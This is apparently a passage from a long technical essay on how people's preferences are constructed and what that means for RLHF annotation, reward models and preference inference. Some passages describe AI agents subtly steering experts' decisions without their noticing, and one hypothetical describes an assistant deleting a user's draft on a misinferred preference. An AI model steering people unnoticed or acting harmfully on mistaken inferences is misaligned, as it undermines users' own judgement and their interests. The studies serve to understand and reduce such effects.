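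The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to show that the finding didn't apply to economics. They listed 13 possible explanations, including low stakes, a habit of naming high selling prices as a bargaining move, and the experimenters being psychologists. They designed experiments to rule most of them out. One group received a flat fee, while the other played one of its decisions for real money. When people chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time in the flat-fee group and 70% of the time in the real-money group. Asking for a bet's dollar equivalent instead of a selling price didn't remove the reversals either.

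In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to locate the error. They took people who chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, and offered them a choice between each bet and a sum of money between the two prices. A woman in this group might price the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $7, and be offered $5 for certain. If she prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safe bet, her choices are circular. If she prefers $5 to both bets, her choices are consistent, but she has overpriced the long shot. Circular choices accounted for about a tenth of the reversals, and overpricing only the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds.

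This somewhat supports collecting choices instead of prices, since most of these people ranked the options consistently when they only had to choose. It is also a reason for caution about methods that ask annotators how much they would pay for a better reply. A developer could have some annotators both choose between replies and price them, then count how often the two rankings disagree.

### Frames and anchors

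The wording of a question can change choices even when the response scale stays the same. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this version, 72% chose the first programme. Other people read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

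Prospect theory attributes the difference to a shift in the reference point. Critics have questioned whether the two versions mean the same thing, because "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200. David Mandel reported in 2014 that the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200", but Uri Simonsohn reported that it persisted. The dispute matters for annotation because two questions that look equivalent to a developer may mean different things to the person reading them.

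Arbitrary numbers can also influence how much people will pay. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy various products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The researchers called this coherent arbitrariness, because the prices depended on an irrelevant number but were sensibly ordered.

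In 2012, however, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported that arbitrary anchors had little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods. Anchors are harder to ignore when they could be informative. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents and students valued houses after seeing listing prices that researchers had altered. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listing prices influenced them as much as they influenced the students. The students admitted this influence, but the agents largely denied it.

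Anchors harm training data made of scores more than data made of comparisons. One annotator might start the day with an excellent reply and then score replies A and B at 50 and 60, while another starts with a terrible reply and scores them at 70 and 80. Both prefer B, but a developer who has only the first annotator's score for B and the second's for A will see 60 against 70 and conclude that A is better. Bradley-Terry training on each annotator's own comparisons avoids this error because both annotators rank B above A.

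### How a question could build a preference

Showing that answers change with the question doesn't explain how. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed a mechanism in 2007, which they called query theory:

1. A person faced with a valuation asks herself a series of questions, such as "Why would I want this?" and "Why wouldn't I?"
2. She answers them one at a time from memory.
3. The task determines which question comes first. Someone selling a mug starts with reasons to keep it, and someone buying it starts with reasons to keep the money.
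4. Answering the first question makes it harder to recall answers to the second.
5. Her valuation reflects the balance of what she has recalled.

A hypothetical annotator knows three merits and three faults of a reply. When asked whether the reply is helpful, she recalls all three merits and then only one fault. When asked whether it is harmful, she recalls all three faults and then only one merit. If each point counts equally, the reply scores +2 in the first case and −2 in the second, although she knows the same things about it in both.

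Johnson and colleagues tested the theory on the endowment effect, the tendency to ask more for something one owns than one would have paid for it. They asked people to list their thoughts while pricing a mug. Sellers tended to think of its attractions earlier than buyers did. When the researchers made people consider the reasons for and against having the mug in the opposite order, the gap between selling and buying prices largely disappeared. This second result is the stronger evidence because the researchers set the order themselves, whereas people listing thoughts freely might be justifying a price they have already settled on.

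If query theory describes annotators, a developer could ask each of them for merits and faults separately, and vary which comes first. This would take more time, and giving reasons could change annotators' preferences, as writing them down changed what students chose in the poster experiment. But at least the wording of the main question would no longer determine which reasons annotators think of first.

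### Answers from people with no opinion

Query theory assumes that people have relevant considerations to recall. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people who answer survey questions have none, and he called their answers non-attitudes. His best evidence came from interviews that asked the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960 whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business.

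Converse's argument depends on how the correlation between a person's answers changes over time. Suppose 30% of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If the answers divide evenly, the correlation between any two interviews is 0.3, whether they are two years apart or four. If people instead had real opinions that drifted, a correlation of 0.3 after two years would fall to about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 after four. Converse found hardly any decline over time, as the first model predicts.

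Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions would produce the same pattern. Someone whose stable opinion lies between "agree" and "disagree" will sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. When Achen corrected for this kind of error, people's attitudes looked much more stable. But vagueness can't explain a result that George Bishop and colleagues published in 1980. They asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that didn't exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

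An annotator has an advantage over these respondents because she can see two actual replies. She may still have no view on which of two summaries of a trade dispute is more politically neutral. But the form requires her to choose one, and her choice goes into the dataset with the same weight as everyone else's.

### The case for preferences that were there all along

In 1996 Plott, who had earlier tried to remove preference reversals, proposed a way to reconcile them with economic theory. Under his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. He argued that people's first responses to an unfamiliar task are impulsive, and that only their later responses reveal what they want.

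Some experiments support this. Someone who chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $7 will buy the long shot for $7, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for $4, which leaves her with no bet and $3 less. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that preference reversals fell sharply after people went through a few such trades. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that reversals also became less common in repeated auctions.

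People learn from the trades that inconsistency loses them money, but they don't learn which of the two original rankings was the real one. Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden suggested in 2003 that markets may shape preferences instead of uncovering them. In their repeated auctions, people's bids tended to move towards the previous round's price, even though that price gave them no information about what the item was worth to them. So bids in a market could converge without anyone having learned more about their own preferences.

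John List (2003) looked for practised preferences at a sports memorabilia show. He gave people one of two collectables at random and offered to swap it for the other. About half should have accepted, since about half would have received the one they liked less. About 45% of professional dealers swapped, compared with 23% of ordinary visitors. Visitors who often traded behaved much like dealers. List later gave randomly chosen people trading experience and found that it weakened the endowment effect, which suggests that the difference doesn't arise only because people who care less about what they already own are more likely to become traders.

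Traders learn quickly whether they regret a swap. The estate agents had years of experience too, but they may rarely find out how much a listing price influenced a particular valuation. Annotators are more like the agents, since they seldom learn what happened to a user who acted on a reply. Plott's hypothesis is therefore no defence of current training data, because if he is right, most annotators' clicks are the impulsive first responses he expected practice to replace.

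In 2008 Itamar Simonson defended stable preferences in a different way, pointing out that most evidence for construction comes from choices between options that researchers designed to be closely matched. A hotel guest choosing a pillow from a menu may well pick "medium" because it is in the middle. But whether she sleeps well on it depends on her neck and habits, which the menu doesn't change. Simonson calls such dispositions inherent preferences and argues that people can have them for products that don't exist yet. In 2011 he and Aner Sela reported that identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins did in several consumer tastes, including liking for chocolate and science fiction films.

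Simonson's claim is hard to test for any one preference, because we can always say afterwards that someone who enjoys a new product was disposed to enjoy it. It is also compatible with Slovic's thesis, since a person can form a preference for a pillow while comparing the options and still have a stable disposition to sleep badly on it. This difference between preferences and dispositions suggests that developers should collect judgements of a chatbot's advice from people who have used it, as well as from people who have only read it.

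### Inconsistency in annotation data

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) applied this research to RLHF in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They argue that developers have worked hard on combining annotators' responses without first checking whether the responses are preferences. They divide responses into four types, and their examples all come from annotators who scored the same chatbot reply more than once on a 100-point scale.

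| Type | Reply and scores | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference but must answer | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: she builds one from what is salient | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the elicitation and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task or her attention failed | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
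| Genuine preference, perhaps not yet firm | Agreement with a political remark about insurrections: 63 and 85 | Use for training and represent disagreement |

The scores come from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. The researchers also used PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. In each dataset, the researchers looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

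Only part of the second figure concerns equivalent prompts. The 673 observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of the pairs one prompt was more harmful than the other, so annotators should have given them different scores. For the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. The published counts are also inconsistent, since the detailed breakdown implies about 368 gaps of more than 15 points but the overall count is 240. The 29% is therefore a better guide to the effect of wording than the headline 35.7%, though it comes from only three pairs.

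In the most extreme case, an annotator scored one request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a reworded version 0. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a constructed preference. But the second version referred to maximising power output, and someone who knows little about reactors might have taken it for an engineering question. The annotator could have had a stable view about sabotage and not recognised that the request involved it.

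The examples in the table come from 44 PRISM cases in which the same person scored identical replies at least 15 points apart. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine preference. They selected the cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% classified as non-attitudes is not an estimate for annotations in general. The 25 cases are less than 4% of the 683 candidate pairs, but the researchers did not classify the other 92 inconsistent pairs.

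The researchers also report that every inconsistency on generic content, such as greetings, was a non-attitude. This is close to true by definition, since they distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference. Some of the variation may instead arise because PRISM shows annotators replies from several models side by side, so the same greeting could reasonably score lower next to a better one.

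In PluriHarms, annotators with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness and doesn't cancel out. The limits of the scale may explain part of this. An annotator who scores every alarming prompt between 90 and 100 can't produce a 15-point gap, while one who scores them between 40 and 80 easily can. Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore mean removing lenient ones.

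In small groups, a majority can also change by chance, depending on who leaves. If three of five annotators call a prompt harmless and two of those three drop out, the verdict becomes harmful. To interpret the 18.6%, we would need to know what share of verdicts change when the same number of annotators leave at random. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting annotators this way produces a better reward model.

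The evidence against some of the simpler explanations is stronger. Inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by recruiting a different kind of annotator.

Defenders of standard methods can reply that a richer noise model would account for all this. On this view, someone who chooses reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences that vary because the person is weighing legitimate considerations. But they object that the same 75% could come from someone who always clicks the reply on the left, if A appears there three times out of four. The noise model would fit both people equally well, even though the developer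 can learn about A only from the first person's choices.

### Experts and a coin flip

Greetings and vague political questions are easy cases for the constructed-preference view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested professionals working on a problem in their own field. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI coding agent and advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advisory programme.

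The task involved four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists them: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of cost, which of two statistical comparisons to use, whether to assess all farms or only those enrolled, and whether to weight farms by production. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour, but participants didn't know this. The agent had to argue honestly for its option, and Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that it also had to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

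Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip had decided which option that was, so without any influence the figure would have been about 50%. Agreement was highest on the measure of productivity, at 92%, and lowest on which farms to assess, at 81%, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

The agent also influenced participants who had stated a view before it gave its own. They switched in 60% of cases when it disagreed with them and in 6% when it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that 54% recommended expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't, and that the main analysis didn't reach statistical significance (p = 0.069). By then participants had numerical results to compare with a fixed threshold, but those results depended on their earlier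 decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leanings alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Most remembered their decisions accurately, so this differs from the choice blindness in the swapped-photograph experiment. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

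The researchers strengthened the agents' leanings to make the effect measurable, and they studied only one task, so everyday influence may be weaker. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. These limitations make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they don't account for the effect itself, since a coin flip doesn't depend on a participant's skill or prior opinion.

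It is less clear that the participants did anything wrong. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), a post published with the paper, notes that such questions often have more than one reasonable answer. Someone who accepts a good argument for a defensible option may be reasoning well, and someone who goes along with a competent colleague on a close call is saving effort. But half the participants would have heard an equally honest case for the opposite option, so we can't tell from their choices what they would have preferred after hearing both cases.

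This matters when annotators use AI help to judge long or technical replies. If people who would otherwise divide evenly choose the reply the assistant favours 86% of the time, a Bradley-Terry model will learn a score gap of 1.82 between the two replies, even though the annotators had no common preference. In the experiment the coin flips cancel out across participants, but in a real annotation project everyone might use the same assistant, and its leaning would enter the reward model as if it were human opinion. A developer could reduce the problem by collecting a first judgement without help, or by having the assistant present the best case for each reply.

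### Checks that developers can run

The simplest check is to show annotators some of the same items again. If 80% of repeated choices match, annotators may have a firm preference in 60% of cases and guess in the rest, since 60% plus half of the remaining 40% is 80%. They may instead have a preference in every case but click on the preferred reply only 89% of the time. The developer should discard the guesses if the first explanation is right and keep everything if the second is.

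A third showing can't separate these explanations, because both predict that all three choices will match 70% of the time. With four showings, they predict 65% and 62%, which would take a lot of data to tell apart. Converse and Achen's disagreement is another form of this problem. Comparing types of item may be more useful than adding repetitions, since guessing should be concentrated on items that give people little basis for choosing. The second showing also has to come long enough after the first for annotators to forget their answer, or their preferences will look more stable than they are.

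Rewording an item can reveal that annotators are responding to how it is phrased, but not which phrasing produces the better judgement. The test works only if both versions mean the same thing to the annotators. The developer could check this by asking some of them, after the main task, to explain both versions in their own words. This would have helped show whether the annotator who gave the reactor requests 100 and 0 had misunderstood one of them.

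The developer can detect the influence of order by showing the same annotator a pair in both orders. Randomising the order without repeating the pair takes fewer annotations, but it doesn't identify an annotator who always clicks on the left. Her choices become random with respect to the content, which pulls every score gap towards zero.

None of these checks can detect annotators who interpret the question differently from one another but consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may read as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Both would pass every test of stability, and a developer might conclude that they have different values and build a separate model for each. The two might agree completely if the form asked about information and support separately. Asking annotators what they take the criteria to mean can reveal such differences,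 as can statistical tests of whether an item works differently across groups. Consistency checks also miss stable biases, such as always preferring the longer reply.

A "no preference" option deals with guessing more directly, and it can change the scores considerably. Suppose that 20 of 100 annotators prefer reply A, 10 prefer reply B, and 70 have no preference. If the form forces a choice and the 70 split evenly, A wins 55 to 45, which gives a score gap of 0.20. If the 70 can opt out and the developer drops their responses, A wins 20 to 10 and the gap is 0.69. The second gap describes only the annotators who have a preference, but the developer can record the opt-outs as well to show that most have none.

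Some people will use a "no preference" option to avoid effort. Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported in 2002 that offering "no opinion" in surveys didn't make the remaining answers more reliable, and that some people who chose it probably had opinions. Others won't use the option even when they should. TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult factual questions and could say that they didn't know. Far fewer did so when they saw AI suggestions, which were deliberately wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the suggestions, while their confidence nearly doubled. Annotators should therefore be able to say that they have no preference before they see an assistant's suggestion.

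If the checks show that wording or order matters, a developer can include the form of the question as an input to the reward model, alongside the reply. The model can then estimate how much of a score comes from appearing on the left and remove it, because nobody thinks position makes a reply better. Wording is harder to correct for. Suppose 60% of annotators call a reply safe for teenagers when asked about safety, and 60% call it harmful when asked about harm. The model can learn both figures accurately, but the developer still has to decide how much each question should count toward the reply's single score.

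## Separating what people want from how they choose

A developer who corrects a reward model for annotators' habit of clicking on the left assumes that the habit is unrelated to what they want. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, but the clicks alone don't support it, because they would look the same if annotators actually preferred whichever response was on the left. Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how she chooses, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner can't separate the two without further assumptions, however much of her behaviour it observes.

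### Three explanations of one choice rate

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function records how good each action is for her in each situation. The planner, which includes her skills, habits and biases, turns the reward function into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. This is true because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

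The proof assumes that people always do the same thing in the same situation, but the idea also applies to an annotator who picks a friendly reply over an accurate one 80% of the time. At least three explanations fit her choices.

| Explanation | Reward of friendly reply minus reward of accurate one | Chance that she picks the friendly reply |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy maximiser | 1.39 | 1 / (1 + exp(−1.39)) = 80% |
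| Noisy minimiser | −1.39 | 1 / (1 + exp(−1.39)) = 80% |
| Fixed habit | 0 | 80%, whatever the rewards |

The noisy minimiser tends to pick the reply that is worse for her, as if she followed the Boltzmann rule with β at −1 instead of 1. A chatbot should give the annotator friendly replies if she is a maximiser and accurate ones if she is a minimiser. If she is following a habit, it doesn't matter which kind she gets.

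Several reward functions can fit a person's behaviour even when she always chooses optimally, but a learner can narrow them down by watching her in enough different environments. Further observation doesn't help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because they assume the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

They also show how much a machine could lose through this ignorance. A machine's regret is the difference between the most reward it could have brought about and the reward it does. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. If the largest is 100 points, the machine can't rule out losing at least 50. This is a worst case, and a machine that gave little weight to absurd reward functions would have much lower expected regret. But it would need grounds other than behaviour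 for calling them absurd.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

A noisy minimiser sounds contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue in four steps that this doesn't favour the sensible explanation:

1. Any planner and reward function together produce the behaviour, so a program that describes both is almost a program for the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
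2. The habit explanation is that program plus a reward of zero, so it is about as short as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation must also separate the person's mistakes from her wants, which takes extra information. It has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number raises her bid for chocolate, and why it raises her bid for wine less.
4. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the reward function and one for the planner. The two are therefore about equally simple.

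Suppose the shortest program for an annotator's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. The habit explanation adds 100 bits and the sensible one adds 10,000. If each extra bit halves an explanation's initial probability, as in the standard formalisation of Occam's razor, the habit explanation starts out 2^9,900 times as probable as the sensible one. Observing the annotator can't change that ratio, because both explanations predict exactly the same behaviour.

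Step 3 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what is rational, and that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to separate wants from mistakes without finding one. Someone might yet find one, but step 4 doesn't depend on the conjecture, so simplicity would still fail to distinguish a reward function from its opposite. A critic could also design a programming language that expresses the sensible explanation as a single symbol, but would first have to decide which explanation is sensible. Accounting for the program's running time doesn't solve the problem either.

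### What else a learner could use

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Developers could build these assumptions into a machine.

This deals well with the minimiser, since hardly anyone thinks annotators try to pick the worse reply. It is less useful for biases. In a study by Slovic and Tversky that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people disagreed about which answers to the Allais choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Two developers who agree that an annotator is not a minimiser could still disagree about whether her liking for friendly replies is a bias.

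Other kinds of evidence can also narrow the possibilities. Suppose a developer tells the annotator that the friendly reply contains an error, and her rate of choosing it falls from 80% to 20%. A fixed habit can't explain the change unless she has a second habit for replies with known errors, and to rule that out we have to assume that she chooses in the same way in both cases. We would expect the change from a maximiser who cares about accuracy, but also from a minimiser with the opposite rewards.

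What she says about her choice has the same limitation, because speech is behaviour too, and someone who consistently acted against her own goals would also mislead others about them. The developer still has to assume that people mostly try to get what they want. With this modest assumption, verbal reports, response times and reactions to new information all become useful evidence about what people want.

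Knowing the mechanism could help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he is betting as if he does. She calls, matching his bet so that they compare hands. She may want to win money and think, given the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her reward functions in these two cases are exact opposites.

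If Alice were a computer program, we could tell what she wants by reading the code, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is below 50%.

Neurons have no labels showing which ones encode value, and Hayden and Niv argue that signals in the orbitofrontal cortex might encode the identity of a juice instead. Partial knowledge of how people choose can still rule out some planners. If researchers showed that annotators working at speed rely mostly on habit, a developer would have a reason to trust their slower judgements more. That reason would rest on another normative assumption, that a habit which ignores its consequences is a poor guide to what someone wants.

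### Learning with a model of the mistakes

In practice, researchers choose a planner and see what preferences it implies. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built one of the first learners that allowed for false beliefs and impatience. They used hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value and k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the first counts as $3.44 and the second as $3.23.

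In one of their examples, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose a doughnut gives her a pleasure of 4 on arrival and a regret of 2 one step later, while the café gives her 3 on arrival and 5 one step later. She starts five steps from the doughnut shop and eight from the café, and k is 1, so each pleasure or regret is divided by one plus the number of steps until she feels it. At the start, the doughnut is worth 4/6 − 2/7 = 0.38 and the café is worth 3/9 + 5/10 = 0.83, so she heads for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 4 − 2/2 = 3 and the café, now three steps away, is worth 3/4 + 5/5 = 1.75, so she goes in. A learner that ignored impatience would have trouble explaining why she took the route to the café.

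Someone who can foresee her own temptation may take a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues built a learner that considers both people who foresee temptation and people who don't, along with different tastes, beliefs, levels of impatience and amounts of random error. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is, given the route. Given one person who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, it calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café. A model that left out impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise.

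The 59% is only slightly better than even, and it rises if the learner initially assigns a lower probability to large random errors. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain such routes, after showing them earlier trips on which the walker had gone to the café. Explanations that mentioned giving in to temptation or avoiding it got the highest ratings. This is evidence that some of the learner's normative assumptions match people's, but it can't show that those assumptions are correct, because Alice is imaginary and has no true preference to check them against.

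False beliefs complicate the inference further. A person who takes the long route may be avoiding doughnuts, or she may be going to a noodle shop that she doesn't know is closed. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. His choice fits both explanations, but if the learner already has the information that he hates anchovies, a mistake becomes the more likely one.

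Skalse and Abate (2024) later found a limit to this approach. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* shows that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best course of action for them. Even with an exact model of Alice's impatience, a learner might therefore be unable to work out where to take her.

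### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a learner that assumes the wrong one can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A learner that attributed her behaviour to impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late at night, and an assistant acting on that inference could delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

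Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner. They tested it on 12 kinds of simulated person, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or impatient, who moved around small grids with rewards in some squares. To get past Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they had to add assumptions, including that each simulated person planned the same way on every grid. One version of their method also learned from 7,000 examples with known rewards. Another used no known rewards, but started with a network trained to plan optimally and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

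They scored each method by how much reward a machine could collect for the person if it acted on the inferred rewards. On average, the method that assumed an optimal person earned 67% of the maximum, and the one that assumed the Boltzmann rule earned 80%. Learning the biases raised this to 90% with known rewards and 86% without them. However, the network was an imperfect planner, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this lost far more reward than learning the biases gained. When the simulated person was optimal, inference with an exact planner earned 98%, compared with 87% for the learned planner with known rewards. But the exact planner was useful only when its assumption about the person was nearly right. It earned only 9% for a person who was optimal apart from random errors.

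Neural networks have improved greatly since 2019, so an imperfect planner should now cause smaller errors, but the need for extra assumptions remains. When Shah and colleagues removed the optimal starting point, the method without known rewards earned about 3% of the maximum, because nothing led the network to model the person as seeking rewards rather than avoiding them.

### When mistakes reveal more

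Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a learner can often infer more from someone whose mistakes it understands than from someone perfectly rational. A perfect chooser picks A over B every time, whether A is better by 0.1 or by 10. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule with β at 1 picks A 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and almost always when it is 10, so a learner can estimate the gap from how often she errs. Reward models already depend on this when they turn an 80% choice rate into a gap of 1.39.

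Chan and colleagues simulated people with eight kinds of departure from rational planning, including optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control. In small random environments, every kind except a form of loss aversion had at least one setting that made the person's rewards easier to infer than a rational person's. They then simulated drivers who cared about speed to different degrees. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the same two cars, however much they cared about speed. The learner could therefore only guess which of four reward functions a driver had, giving the true one a probability of about 25%. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, while the others merged. With these drivers, the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%.

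This works only if the learner has roughly the right model. When it treated biased people as rational people who make random errors (the Boltzmann assumption), its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further away, and the learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better. In many cases, a learner whose model included the right kind of bias did better than one using the Boltzmann assumption, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong.

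All of this evidence comes from simulations because, as Chan and colleagues explain, checking an inference about a real person would require knowing her true reward function, and any method of finding it would involve its own assumptions about her biases. Real people also have several biases at once, some of which psychologists haven't yet described. The result is a good reason to study how annotators choose, but it doesn't mean that a developer with only a rough idea of their biases can benefit from them.

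### How much a small error can matter

A small change in the choice model can greatly change the inferred rewards. For example, one learner might use the Bradley-Terry model, while another adds the assumption that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues did. For any given score gap, the two models' predictions differ by at most five percentage points, but the learners can infer very different score gaps from the same choices.

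| Observed choice rate | Gap under Bradley-Terry | Gap with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| 94% | 2.75 | 4.49 |
| 94.9% | 2.92 | 6.80 |
| 95% | 2.94 | Infinite |

The two learners infer nearly the same score gaps when annotators are divided, but completely different ones when annotators are almost unanimous. A developer can limit the damage by capping the scores, but the size of the largest gaps, which reinforcement learning exaggerates, still depends on a guess about how often annotators stop paying attention.

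Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a more extreme result for tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any choice model and any set of observed actions, they can construct an imaginary person whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as we like in every situation, but for whom the learner infers a reward function with a squared error more than half the largest possible. They construct this person by changing probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, which they accept is unlikely in practice.

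They also prove a more encouraging result for cases where the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward changes, a condition called strong log-concavity. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant times the average error in the choice model, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so halving the choice model's error halves this bound. Many models of biased people meet the condition, but the model with 10% random answers doesn't, because the probability of choosing a reply levels off at 5% however bad the reply is.

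Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong location for the pad. As the researchers made its choice model more like the real players, its error shrank steadily. This is some of the only evidence from real people. However, the learner had to infer just one number, and the researchers pooled all ten players into a single model. An annotator's reward function for chatbot replies has far more parts that a learner could get wrong.

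Learners can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who can't properly evaluate the cheaper of two packages and buys the flashy one. A robot that doesn't account for this will infer that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a person's choice is the worst for her true goal among the options the robot assumes she had, and the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite goal. An annotator who never scrolls to the end of a long reply is in a similar position to the shopper, because she hasn't compared the two replies in full.

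### Judging clips by what they lose

Even a careful annotator may judge clips by a different standard from the one the learner assumes. The usual choice model assumes that people comparing short clips of a robot's behaviour add up the reward in each one. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) that people instead judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

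Suppose a car loses 1 point for every second before it reaches its destination. Two clips last two seconds each, and neither includes the arrival. In one, the car takes the shortest route. In the other, it drives directly away from the destination. Each clip contains a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each half the time. But driving away has wasted four seconds, two on the way out and two on the way back. The regrets are 0 and 4, and the regret model predicts

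P(shortest route over driving away) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) = 98%.

If people choose this way, a learner that adds up rewards still has to account for the 98%. It might infer that the stretch of road on the shortest route is pleasant in itself. It might then send the car along that stretch on trips to other destinations.

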